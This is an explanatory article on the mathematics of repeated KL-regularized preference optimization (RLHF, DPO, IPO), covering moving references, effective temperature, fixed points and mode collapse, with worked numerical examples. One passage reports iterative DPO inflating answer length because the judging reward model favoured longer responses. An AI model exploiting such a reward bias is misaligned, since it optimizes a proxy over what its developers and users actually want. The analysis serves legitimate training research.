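# What repeated rounds of KL-regularized preference optimization converge to

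## What one round does and what passes to the next

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after its main training. People, or another model standing in for them, choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes responses like the chosen one more probable. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, aims at the same result with a simpler loss. Both methods penalize the model's distance from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training.

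Developers often repeat preference optimization by sampling fresh responses from the improved model, collecting comparisons on them and training again. Some also replace the reference model with the last round's result, so that the next round's KL penalty is measured from there. The repeated rounds form a dynamical system, a rule that takes one model and returns the next. The models may converge, move toward an extreme or cycle, depending on what a single round computes and what carries over to the next.

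### Policies, comparisons and scores

A language model's policy, written π, is the probability it assigns to each possible response to a given prompt. The policy before the first round is π_0, and the policy after round k is π_k. The formulas below cover one prompt at a time, since a model with enough capacity can solve the optimization for each prompt separately.

A preference comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a verdict. Most of the theory assumes that verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response y has a score r(y) and the chance that y beats y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. A response wins 50 percent of the time when the scores are equal, 73 percent when its score is higher by 1, and 88 percent when it is higher by 2. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. The model cannot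 represent cyclic preferences, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Such preferences have no score to maximize, so they require a game-theoretic target instead.

Nobody observes r directly, so RLHF estimates it with a second network, the reward model. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to fit this model, maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable.

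The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

It is zero when the two policies agree. Because the sum weights each response by π and not by π_ref, the cost is high for a policy that often gives responses the reference almost never gives, and modest for one that merely stops giving some common responses. One round of training against a reward model then maximizes

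E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where E_π[r] is the average score of responses sampled from π and β is the penalty weight. A small β lets the model move a long way in one round, which is why its inverse, η = 1/β, acts as a step size.

### The solution of one round

Suppose the reference gives every response some probability. Let Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), and define the policy

π_new(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

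Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π_new(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r in the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π_new)

The term β log Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same. So the objective has exactly one maximizer, π_new, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and divides by Z so that the results sum to one. Any other policy's objective value is below the maximum by β times its divergence from π_new. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use this identity in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* to convert a shortfall in the objective into a distance from the ideal policy.

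Suppose the reference gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their scores are 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1. The multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so the new probabilities are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The average score rises from 0.70 to 1.35, and subtracting the KL divergence of 0.32 gives an objective of 1.03. A policy that always answered C would score 2, but its KL divergence would be log(1/0.2) = 1.61, giving an objective of 0.39, which is lower than the 0.70 from not training at all. With β = 0.5, the new probabilities would be 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80.

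In the formula, a smaller β always gives a higher average score, but in real training too small a β can make the model worse. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) ran DPO on two 7-billion-parameter models at a range of penalty weights β and scored them on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. The model built on Mistral 7B scored 7.57 before training, 14.03 at β = 0.1, 16.25 at β = 0.01 and 12.36 at β = 0.005. The Tulu 2 model peaked at 10.46 at β = 0.02 and degenerated at 0.005. Liu and colleagues found that a weak penalty drives a small share of tokens to extreme probabilities, and they suspect that this destabilizes the model.

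A round also cannot introduce responses that the reference rules out. The multiplier exp(r/β) is finite, so a response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero however high its reward, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, observe that language models avoid exact zeros because they give every token some probability at each step. In practice, though, a particular long response can be so unlikely that no feasible number of samples would contain it, and training cannot reward a response that is never sampled.

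### The same solution without a reward model

DPO reaches π_new without estimating r as a separate step. Subtract the expression for r(y′) from the one for r(y), and Z drops out:

r(y) − r(y′) = β log(π_new(y)/π_ref(y)) − β log(π_new(y′)/π_ref(y′))

The right-hand side contains only the policy and the reference, so the policy can serve as its own reward model. DPO scores each response y as β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), applies the logistic function to the difference between two responses' scores, and trains π to predict the recorded preferences.

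To see why this ends at π_new, consider all comparisons of y with y′. Let p be the true chance that y wins and q the chance implied by the policy's implicit scores. The average loss on the pair is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = p. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, a single policy can achieve q = p on every pair. The differences between its implicit scores β log(π/π_ref) must equal the differences between the true scores r, so the implicit scores equal r plus a constant, and the policy is π_new. In the example, the log-ratio is log(0.53/0.2) ≈ 0.97 for C and log(0.18/0.5) ≈ −1.03 for A, a difference of 2, which matches the gap between their true scores.

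The argument assumes that preferences follow Bradley–Terry, that the reference has full support, and that the comparisons connect all the responses, directly or through chains of other comparisons. It also assumes that the model can represent π_new and that there is enough data for observed win rates to match the true ones. Under these assumptions, it makes no difference which pairs the annotators saw more often. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) calls this invariance fragile, because without Bradley–Terry the choice of pairs changes the result.

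Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a method from Azar and colleagues on which Chen and colleagues build their analysis, makes the dependence explicit. Let P be the matrix of win probabilities, with P_ij the chance that response i beats response j, and let μ be the distribution from which the opponents come. Then (Pμ)_i is response i's average win rate. IPO maximizes the policy's average win rate minus the usual penalty. This is the RLHF objective with a win rate where the score stood, so the solution follows at once:

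π ∝ π_ref exp(η P μ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the exponential applies to each response separately. In training, IPO minimizes a squared error that, whenever i beats j, pulls the gap between log(π_i/π_ref,i) and log(π_j/π_ref,j) toward η/2. Chen and colleagues prove that the two forms have the same solution. Setting the derivative to zero requires that, for each i, the log-ratio exceed its average under μ by η((Pμ)_i − 1/2), and exponentiating that condition gives the formula.

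Even when a score exists, the gap between two responses' win rates depends on their opponents. In the three-response example, if the opponent is nearly always A, then C wins 88 percent of its comparisons and B wins 73 percent, a lead of 0.15. If the opponent is nearly always C, the win rates are 50 and 27 percent, and the lead grows to 0.23. Under DPO, the lead would be 1 in both cases. The papers also use different notation. Chen and colleagues write β for the step size, Huang and colleagues write η for it, and Xiong, Dong and colleagues use η for the penalty weight.

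### Four choices in every round

To run a second round, a developer has to choose which weights to start training from, which model to use as the reference for the KL penalty, which model will generate the responses for comparison, and whether to keep the old reward model or retrain it on the new comparisons.

Papers tend to update the reference, the sampler and the starting point together. In the algorithms of Huang and colleagues, each round's result becomes all three for the next round. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) notes that the reference is usually both the fine-tuned model and the point where optimization begins. Changing them together can make an experiment hard to interpret. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports repeated DPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to test whether a trained-in persona grows stronger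 from cycle to cycle. The persona did not grow when every cycle restarted from the initial model. But in that paper the reference is always the model the cycle starts from, so restarting also reset the reference, and the experiment doesn't show which of the two changes mattered.

The closed form separates the effects of the starting weights and the reference, at least for exact optimization. The starting weights don't appear in the objective, which has a single maximizer, so an optimizer that finds it reaches the same result from any start. The reference is a factor in that maximizer. Suppose round one of the example has produced π_1 = (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). If round two starts from π_1 but keeps π_0 as its reference, the maximizer is still π_1 and nothing changes. If it instead starts from π_0 and uses π_1 as its reference, it ends at (0.04, 0.16, 0.80). A single round with half the penalty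 ended at the same distribution, and this match doesn't depend on the particular numbers.

The exact solution does not depend on the sampler as long as training uses a fixed score, whether through a reward model or through DPO under Bradley–Terry. The IPO solution depends on the sampler through μ. If the developer retrains the reward model, r changes from round to round and depends on the sampler, which determines where the reward model has data.

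The starting model still matters in practice, because every training run stops early. The objective is well behaved as a function of probabilities but not as a function of a network's weights. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the initial model gives a best response with probability at least 1/6, but gradient ascent with exact gradients and a fixed reference first drives that probability to nearly zero while the average score climbs. The number of steps needed to come within ε of the best score grows exponentially in 1/√ε. Two runs that would converge to the same model can therefore differ greatly after any practical amount of training. Under exact optimization the starting point would have no effect, so incomplete training may explain why, in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), starting each round from the previous round's model helped more than the extra data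 could account for.

Some work separates the choice of reference from the choice of starting model. Liu and colleagues kept the starting model fixed and ran DPO with two references that were more capable than it. A stronger reference helped, but only when it resembled the model in training, for instance in architecture or pretraining data. The benefit fits the formula, since the reference is a factor in the solution. The formula doesn't include the need for similarity because its derivation assumes that the trained model can reach any policy. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, treat the reference as a separate setting. A fixed reference keeps every round searching near π_0, while one updated each round limits only the size of each step, so the total distance from π_0 can grow. The updated reference did better on test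 problems like the training ones, but they expect a fixed one to cause less forgetting outside that domain.

Chen and colleagues let two of the choices vary continuously. Their reference after round k is proportional to π_k^α times a fixed policy to the power 1 − α, so the reference is fixed when the reference share α is 0 and is the latest policy when α is 1. The on-policy share λ is the fraction of compared responses that come from the latest model, and the rest come from a fixed source.

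### Fixed points, convergence and averages

A fixed point is a policy that another round leaves unchanged. With a fixed reference and a fixed score, exact training reaches one after a single round, as the example showed. With a moving reference, a fixed point must satisfy π = π exp(r/β)/Z, which holds only if every response the policy gives with nonzero probability has the same score. A policy that always answers C is therefore a fixed point, and so is one that always answers A, the worst of the three responses.

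Policies that start near a fixed point need not approach it. Suppose a policy answers C one time in a million and A otherwise. Each round at β = 1 multiplies the odds of C against A by e², about 7.4, so after seven rounds C is the more likely answer. Convergence is a stronger property than being a fixed point, because it requires the policies π_1, π_2, π_3 and so on to approach one particular policy. A convergence theorem has to specify the starting models and parameters for which this happens.

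A convergence claim also has to specify what converges. The last iterate is the model after the final round. The average iterate is the equal mixture of the models from all rounds, which one could run by picking a saved model at random for each prompt. If a policy gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 after every odd round and 0.1 and 0.9 after every even one, the average iterate approaches an even split, but the last iterate does not converge. When preferences can't be represented by a score, the analysis uses games instead, and many theorems for games concern the average. Developers ship a single model, which can keep oscillating between rounds even when a guarantee about the average holds. Xiong, Shi and colleagues instead keep whichever round's model does best on a validation set.

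### Moving references in current training

A static reference is still the common default. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it is most often the instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint.

In TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, a user can move from a fixed reference to a moving one without choosing to. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page, if the user names no reference, the trainer uses the model as it was before training started. That reference stays fixed within a run, but if the user feeds the output of one run into the next and again names no reference, the reference moves fully to the latest model each round. The trainer also has an option to blend the current weights into the reference every few steps, which Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* credits to a paper on "trust-region"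 DPO. TRL also has online trainers, which generate responses during training. Hugging Face lists the ones for online DPO and Nash-MD, a game-theoretic method, as "experimental". Nash-MD's mixture setting blends the model with the reference to generate responses, so it affects sampling but not which model the KL penalty uses as its reference.

The *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes the clearest case among large models. At each iteration, the current model becomes the reference and also generates the sampled responses. The objective and closed form are the same as above, with τ in place of β. Because the new reference makes each iteration a new optimization problem, the team resets the optimizer every time.

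The Kimi update does not exactly solve the problem it starts from. The exact solution requires log Z, which is hard to estimate from a few samples, and the team found that the average reward worked well in its place. Xu and colleagues show that this substitution adds a second penalty, a χ² divergence, which punishes large changes in probability more heavily than KL does. The effect is large when few answers are right. With rewards of 0 or 1, a 20 percent success rate and β = 0.05, by their formulas a wrong answer keeps about 1.7 percent of its former probability, whereas under the exact KL solution it would keep one hundred-millionth. A theory that assumes exact rounds therefore overstates how fast a model like Kimi's changes.

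*Scaling Up RL* (2025) moves the reference less often. The penalty for moving away from an old reference comes to dominate the loss and the updates shrink, so the recipe occasionally replaces the reference with a recent snapshot and restarts the optimizer. Huang and colleagues report that ProRL, a recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek's models also use such resets. In preference training, *TPMM-DPO* (2026) says that each round typically uses the previous round's policy as its reference, and warns that this carries errors from noisy preferences into the next round's objective.

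Other developers have dropped the reference penalty. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that developers often left it out when training reasoning models so that the models would learn faster. The lecture adds that regularization is now returning as tool use spreads, but that it targets the drift between the model in training and the distribution that produced its samples.

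## Many rounds against one fixed reward equal one round with a weaker penalty

The effect of a moving reference is easiest to work out when the scores never change. This is roughly the case when a program checks the answers to mathematics problems, or when a developer uses one frozen reward model in every round. It also holds for DPO if the annotators' verdicts always fit the same Bradley–Terry scores. With exact optimization, the result of repeated rounds then has a closed form, which is the one-round solution with a smaller penalty.

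### The scores add up in the exponent

Round one multiplies each probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Round two takes the result as its reference and does the same again:

π_2 ∝ π_1 exp(r/β) ∝ π_0 exp(r/β) exp(r/β) = π_0 exp(2r/β)

The rescaling constants are the same for every response, so they merge into one. After K rounds,

π_K ∝ π_0 exp(K r/β)

A single round from π_0 with penalty β/K has exactly this solution. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves this for training on checkable answers and calls β/K the "effective temperature".

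Suppose a model gives responses A, B and C with probabilities π_0 = (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), their rewards are r = (0, 1, 2), and β = 1. Response C has the highest reward but is initially the least likely.

| Rounds | A | B | C | Equivalent one-round penalty | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | – | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 1/2 | 0.83 |
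| 3 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 1/3 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 1/4 | 1.81 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.057 | 0.939 | 1/5 | 1.94 |

With a fixed reference, the sequence stops at the second row. Later rounds can still be worth running because each adds new comparisons that improve the estimate of the scores, but the target policy stays the same. To reach the last row with a fixed reference, a developer would have to set β = 0.2 from the start.

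The word "temperature" comes from physics, where a system at temperature T is in a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/T). A hot system spreads over many states, while a cold one is mostly found in those of lowest energy. Annealing means cooling the system slowly. Here the score corresponds to negative energy, the original model's probabilities serve as the starting weights, and the temperature falls from β to β/2 to β/3 over successive rounds. This schedule follows automatically from resetting the reference each round while keeping β fixed.

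If the penalty differs between rounds, the exponents still add, and the equivalent single penalty is 1/Σ(1/β_k), where 1/β_k is the step size of round k. Rounds at β = 1, 2 and 2, in any order, have step sizes of 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which sum to 2, so they end at (0.43, 0.32, 0.26), the same distribution as two rounds at β = 1. Doubling the penalty every round, starting from 1, converges to that same distribution, because the step sizes 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … add up to 2. The model converges to the best response only if the sum of the step sizes grows without bound.

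The scores may also change between rounds. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, train models that take both images and text on about 5,000 easy comparisons, then 9,000 medium ones, then 7,000 hard ones, and reset the reference after each stage. Their result after N stages is π_N ∝ π_0 exp(Σ r_t/β), where r_t denotes the scores that stage t teaches. They consider the resets an advantage because each one returns the KL penalty to zero, so a distant reference does not hold the model back. If all three stages taught the same scores, three stages at their β of 0.1 would end where one stage at 0.033 would.

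### How much restraint a moving reference removes

When each round penalizes divergence only from the previous round's model, the penalty can stay small in every round while the model drifts far from the original. In the example, the divergences KL(π_{k+1}‖π_k) of the five rounds are 0.12, 0.28, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, a total of 0.91, but the final model's divergence from the original, KL(π_5‖π_0), is 4.22. KL divergences do not add across rounds, so a developer has to measure total drift against π_0 directly.

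This also affects how to interpret experiments that compare fixed and moving references. Xiong, Shi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model to solve mathematics problems with the help of code, at a penalty weight of 0.1. Before preference training, it solved 77.5 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school questions, and 46.1 percent in the harder MATH set. Repeated training with a fixed reference raised these scores to 79.9 and 48.0 percent, and updating the reference every round raised them to 83.9 and 51.2 percent. The moving reference did clearly better at that setting, but the annealing identity predicts a gap of this kind even if moving the reference only weakens the penalty, because K rounds at 0.1 have the same target policy as a fixed reference at 0.1/K. Isolating the effect of moving the reference would require a comparison with a fixed reference at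 that smaller value.

Four rounds at a penalty of 0.02 with a moving reference have an effective penalty of 0.005, the value at which Liu and colleagues' Tulu 2 model degenerated in a single round. The four rounds would not necessarily make it degenerate, because each round has a stronger penalty and may be stable.

### Why anyone would run K rounds instead of one

The equality assumes that training covers every possible response, but real training uses a sample. A single round seems to take less computation, but it may not produce the same policy as many rounds.

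Shu and colleagues analyze a method that samples responses from the reference and then trains on them with weights π_new/π_ref, which gives more weight to responses the reference produces too rarely. Very uneven weights waste data, and Shu and colleagues measure this by the effective sample size, which is the number of samples divided by the average squared weight. In the example, a single round at β = 0.2 has to raise C from 0.01 to 0.939, so each sampled C gets a weight of about 94, and the average squared weight is 88. A thousand samples are then equivalent to about eleven, because only about ten of them are C and those ten carry nearly all the weight. In five rounds at β = 1, the average squared weight never exceeds 1.85, so a thousand samples are equivalent to more than 500 in every round.

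Later rounds also sample from a better model. Shu and colleagues prove that, for the same total number of samples, refreshing the sampler each round gives a higher chance of sampling at least one good response, provided the good responses outscore the others and their total starting probability is strictly between 0 and 1. With 100 samples from π_0, the chance of seeing C is 63 percent. With 20 samples from each of π_0 through π_4, it is above 99.9 percent. The theorem assumes exact rounds, which favors refreshing because an exact round raises C's probability even if C has not been sampled. The first 20 samples miss C 82 percent of the time, and a real round trained only on As and Bs would have no direct evidence that C is better.

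Resetting the reference also makes the optimization easier. With a fixed reference, coming within ε of the best score requires a penalty of order ε, which is too weak to protect the best responses in the hard case that Huang and colleagues construct. With resets, the penalty can stay constant while the number of rounds grows like 1/ε. For policies built as a softmax over fixed features, Huang and colleagues prove that the number of gradient steps grows roughly as 1/ε³ for a reset-based method, while a fixed reference can require exponentially many.

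### Every exact round raises the average score

The one-round solution can be rearranged to give the score of each response:

r(y) = β log(π_{k+1}(y)/π_k(y)) + β log Z_k

Averaging both sides over responses from the new model π_{k+1} turns the first term on the right into β KL(π_{k+1}‖π_k). Averaging over responses from the old model π_k turns it into −β KL(π_k‖π_{k+1}). The term β log Z_k is the same in both averages, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

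E_{k+1}[r] − E_k[r] = β [KL(π_{k+1}‖π_k) + KL(π_k‖π_{k+1})]

This relation holds with equality. In round one of the example, the two divergences are 0.124 and 0.088, and their sum, 0.212, equals the rise in average score from 0.110 to 0.322. Since neither divergence can be negative, the average score never falls, and it stays the same only if the round leaves the policy unchanged. A sequence of exact rounds on a fixed score therefore cannot leave a policy and later return to it, because the average score would have to fall.

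The gains in average score need not shrink from round to round. In the example they are 0.21, 0.51, 0.63, 0.35 and 0.12. Shu and colleagues explain that if a is the total step size so far, so that the policy is proportional to π_0 exp(a r), the average score rises with a at a rate equal to the variance of the score under the current policy. At the start the model almost always answers A, so the variance is only 0.12 and the first round gains little. After two rounds all three responses are common and the variance is 0.66. Later C dominates and the variance falls again. A developer who mistook the small first gain for diminishing returns and stopped would miss most of the improvement.

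A good response does not always gain probability. B rises from 0.09 to 0.32 over the first two rounds and then falls to 0.057. A response gains in a round only if its score exceeds β log Z_k, a kind of average of the current scores weighted toward the higher ones. This threshold rises from 0.20 in round one to 0.55 in round two and 1.16 in round three, when it exceeds B's score of 1.

The guarantee covers only the score used in training, and repeated rounds amplify whatever that score rewards, including habits that nobody meant to reward. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (He, Yuan and Gu, 2024) reports three rounds of DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, with a moving reference and the same ranking model, PairRM, judging the responses in every round. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 17.1 percent to 25.4, 26.9 and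 30.0. The average length of its answers also rose, from about 1,700 characters to 2,370, 2,530 and 2,740, which He and colleagues attribute to PairRM's tendency to pick longer responses.

### A bound on the remaining shortfall

The annealing identity also yields a bound on how far the model can be from the best possible score after K rounds. Let r_max be the highest score, and let π_0(best) be the total probability that the original model gives to responses with that score. Since π_K is the solution of a single round at penalty β/K, no other policy does better on that round's objective. One competitor is the policy π* that gives only top-scoring responses, in the same proportions as π_0 does. Its average score is r_max, and its divergence from π_0 is log(1/π_0(best)). Therefore

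E_K[r] − (β/K) KL(π_K‖π_0) ≥ r_max − (β/K) log(1/π_0(best))

Dropping the divergence on the left, which only lowers that side, gives

r_max − E_K[r] ≤ (β/K) log(1/π_0(best))

Doubling the number of rounds halves the bound. The bound depends on the best response's rarity only through a logarithm, so a best response that is a thousand times rarer adds 6.9 to the log term. At β = 1, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 then takes 69 more rounds.

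In the example, log(1/0.01) is 4.61. The bound is 4.61 after one round and 2.30 after two, which is uninformative because no policy can fall short by more than 2. After three rounds the bound is 1.54 and the true shortfall is 0.54. After five, they are 0.92 and 0.06. Most of the gap comes from dropping the KL divergence in the last step of the derivation. After five rounds KL(π_5‖π_0) is 4.22, nearly as large as the 4.61 that the bound keeps. The bound holds in the worst case but predicts the true shortfall poorly, because the shortfall shrinks exponentially once the best response is much more probable than the others.

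For many prompts, Huang and colleagues replace 1/π_0(best) with its average over prompts, which is the average number of samples the base model needs to produce a best response. A few prompts on which the base model almost never succeeds can dominate that average, but the logarithm reduces their effect.

He et al. prove a rate of the same order for iterative DPO, β/K up to logarithmic factors. They assume that preferences follow Bradley–Terry, that the model can represent the exact result of every round, and that log-probability ratios between policies stay bounded. Their bound also includes a term for the error from finite data, which shrinks with more comparisons per round but grows with more rounds or a smaller β. Only the β/K term matches the exact analysis, and with limited data the finite-data term can be larger than it.

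### A round as a proximal-point step

He and colleagues also place these rounds in the family of proximal-point methods, which optimization theorists have studied since the 1960s. A proximal-point method minimizes a function f by solving a series of easier problems. Each one minimizes f plus a penalty on the distance from the current point, and its solution becomes the current point for the next. In preference optimization, f is the negative of the average score, and the distance is KL divergence. KL is a Bregman divergence, which means it measures the gap between a convex function, in this case Σ π log π, and its tangent at a reference point.

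In this reading, the penalty affects how fast the model changes but not where it ends up. Once the model stops changing, successive models are identical, so the penalty is zero for any β. With a fixed reference, the penalty still affects the model at the end, so β determines where the model settles. Xiong, Shi and colleagues make the same distinction, pairing a fixed reference with the aim of maximizing score minus KL and an updated reference with the aim of maximizing the score alone.

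Other papers, including those by Shu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, call the same rounds policy mirror descent. Mirror descent replaces f with its linear approximation at the current point before adding the penalty. The average score E_π[r] = Σ π(y) r(y) is already linear in the probabilities, so the approximation is exact and mirror descent coincides with the proximal-point method. The two can differ when a response's score depends on the policy, as when responses compete against the latest model. He and colleagues also use the proximal-point view to speed up the rounds with techniques such as momentum.

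### The complete list of fixed points

A policy is a fixed point of a moving-reference round exactly when all the responses it gives with nonzero probability have the same score. When the scores are equal, Z equals the responses' common multiplier, so the round changes nothing. With scores 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, the fixed points are "always A", "always B" and "always C". If B and C tied at 2, the fixed points would be "always A" and every mixture of B and C.

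"Always A" is on the list, even though the method is supposed to maximize the score, because the KL penalty never lets a response return from zero probability. If the penalty were the squared distance between the two lists of probabilities, the model would move away from "always A", because a small shift toward C would raise the score in proportion to the shift's size, while the penalty would grow only with its square.

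A model that gives every response some probability ends up at the best of these points. For a response y and a top-scoring response y*, the annealing identity gives

π_K(y)/π_K(y*) = (π_0(y)/π_0(y*)) exp(−K (r_max − r(y))/β)

If y scores lower, the ratio goes to zero. If y also has the top score, the ratio never changes. The limit is therefore π_0 restricted to the top-scoring responses and rescaled. With scores of (0, 2, 2) in the example, the model would converge to (0, 0.9, 0.1), since B started out nine times as likely as C. So when rounds are exact, π_0 determines the limit even if several responses share the top score. He and colleagues remark that one cannot show convergence to a specific optimal policy with such ties, which is too pessimistic for exact rounds but fair for real ones, where errors in the estimated scores can shift the balance between tied responses.

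If the starting model gives some responses zero probability, the same argument applies to the responses that remain. A model that gives only A and B converges to "always B". Near that point, at β = 1, each round multiplies a small probability of A by about 0.37 and a small probability of C by about 2.7. A model can therefore approach "always B", stay near it for several rounds, and then move away. For example, a model might start by answering A and B about half the time each and C once in a million. From round five through round eight it answers B more than 99 percent of the time. Anyone comparing successive models would think it had converged, but C overtakes B in round fourteen.

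### Whether iterative DPO converges to exp(r)

In Appendix J of *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim a different limit. They assume Bradley–Terry preferences and a reference that is replaced by the latest model each round, and they conclude that iterative DPO contracts toward the policy π* ∝ exp(r). Under this policy, the odds of the model giving one response rather than another equal the odds that annotators would prefer it. But the policy gives every response some probability, and the scores differ, so it isn't a fixed point for any β. No sequence of exact rounds can therefore converge to it.

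The error is in one step of the proof. They first derive a correct equation for how the distance to π* changes in a round:

KL(π*‖π_{k+1}) = KL(π*‖π_k) − KL(π_{k+1}‖π_k) − (1/β)(E_{π*}[r] − E_{k+1}[r])

They then drop the last term, arguing that π* maximizes the expected reward, which would make the bracket nonnegative. But a policy that maximizes expected reward gives only top-scoring responses, while exp(r) spreads its probability over all responses. Once the trained model's average score exceeds that of exp(r), the bracket is negative and the last term adds to the distance.

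For example, with a uniform start, r = (0, 1, 2) and β = 1, round one gives (0.09, 0.24, 0.67). This is exp(r) rescaled to sum to 1, so the distance to π* is zero. Round two gives (0.02, 0.12, 0.87), and the distance rises to 0.16. The inequality in the appendix would require this distance to be at most −0.12, but a KL divergence cannot be negative.

Starting from (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), the model first approaches exp(r) and then moves away from it. The distances KL(π*‖π_k) from round zero to round five are 2.83, 1.45, 0.43, 0.01, 0.10 and 0.41. An experiment that stopped after three rounds would seem to confirm the claim almost perfectly. The experiments Li, Zhang and colleagues report do not test the claim, because they use self-play imitation, in which the model learns to match a fixed set of expert responses. Performance leveled off after the third of six iterations, but the expert responses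 gave the model a fixed target to converge to.

The argument in the appendix becomes correct if π* is instead any policy that gives only top-scoring responses. This π* maximizes the expected reward, the bracket is never negative, and KL(π*‖π_k) falls in every round that changes the model. When there is a single best response, KL(π*‖π_k) equals log(1/π_k(best)), so the repaired proposition means that the best response becomes more probable each round. The policy exp(r) results from optimizing against a fixed reference. With a uniform π_0 and β = 1, one round produces it, and further rounds against the same reference leave it unchanged.

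## Collapse onto the highest-scoring responses, and how a partly fixed reference limits it

With a fully moving reference and a fixed score, repeated exact rounds collapse the model onto the highest-scoring responses π_0 can give. By the annealing identity, the limit is π_0 restricted to those responses and rescaled. Let S be the set of those responses and p the total probability π_0 assigns to it. If one response scores highest, the final model gives it every time, which is harmless for an arithmetic problem but a problem for a prompt with many good answers. To preserve some variety, a developer needs to know how quickly the other responses disappear and which settings stop the process early.

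### How fast the other responses disappear

Let Δ be the gap between the highest score and the next highest. Summing the annealing identity over the responses outside S gives the odds against a top-scoring response after K rounds:

(1 − π_K(S))/π_K(S) = (1/p) Σ_{y∉S} π_0(y) exp(−K(r_max − r(y))/β) ≤ ((1 − p)/p) exp(−KΔ/β)

The inequality replaces every score gap with the smallest one. In the running example, π_0 = (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), the scores are 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1, so the bound is 99e^(−K). It guarantees that the combined probability of A and B falls below 1 percent within ten rounds, though this actually happens after seven.

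Under this bound, it takes (β/Δ) log((1 − p)/p) rounds, about 4.6 here, to make up for the rarity of the best response, and each further round divides the remaining odds against it by exp(Δ/β). The earlier β/K bound on the score shortfall doesn't involve Δ, so it stays useful when the two best scores are nearly equal, a case where the new bound becomes very weak.

When scores are nearly tied, collapse happens in stages. If B's score in the example were 1.9 instead of 1, A's probability would fall below 1 percent after four rounds. But the ratio of C's probability to B's would grow by a factor of only e^0.1 per round, so C would not overtake B until round 22. For most of that time the model would mainly answer B, which scores only 0.1 less than C.

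### Entropy can rise before it falls

Shannon entropy, H(π) = −Σ_y π(y) log π(y), measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. With three responses, it ranges from 0, when the model always gives the same answer, to log 3 ≈ 1.10, when all three are equally likely. In the example, the entropies from round zero to round five are 0.36, 0.72, 1.08, 0.93, 0.52 and 0.24. After two rounds the model's answers are almost as varied as they can be, even though it is converging to always answering C.

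To see why, let a be the total step size so far, so that the policy is proportional to π_0 exp(a r). As a grows, entropy changes at the rate −Cov(r, log π), with the covariance taken under the current policy. Entropy therefore rises while better responses tend to be less likely, and falls once they tend to be more likely. If π_0 is uniform, entropy never rises, because the first round already makes better responses more likely. An increase in diversity after one or two rounds therefore doesn't show that the procedure preserves diversity.

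### Which response the model collapses onto

The term "mode collapse" doesn't specify which response the model ends up repeating. In the example, C has the highest score, A is the original model's most likely response, and B is the best response likely to appear in a small sample.

Exact rounds lead to C. Lowering the sampling temperature leads to A instead. Applied to whole responses, it raises π_0 to a power above one and rescales, which favors responses that were already common, whatever their score. Real training may lead to B, because a batch of 20 responses from π_0 usually misses C but contains at least one B 85 percent of the time. If C is also missing from later batches, the model only learns to prefer B over A.

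In practice, the original model's most probable response is often not the highest-scoring one. Liu and colleagues measured how often a model assigned the higher probability to the better of two answers in UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons that GPT-4 scored. Their Mistral model did so for 43.5 percent of pairs before training, which is worse than chance. One round of DPO raised the figure to 49.5 percent at β = 0.1 and to 70.4 percent at β = 0.005. The scores implied by the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) ranked 72 to 77 percent of pairs correctly at every β in that range.

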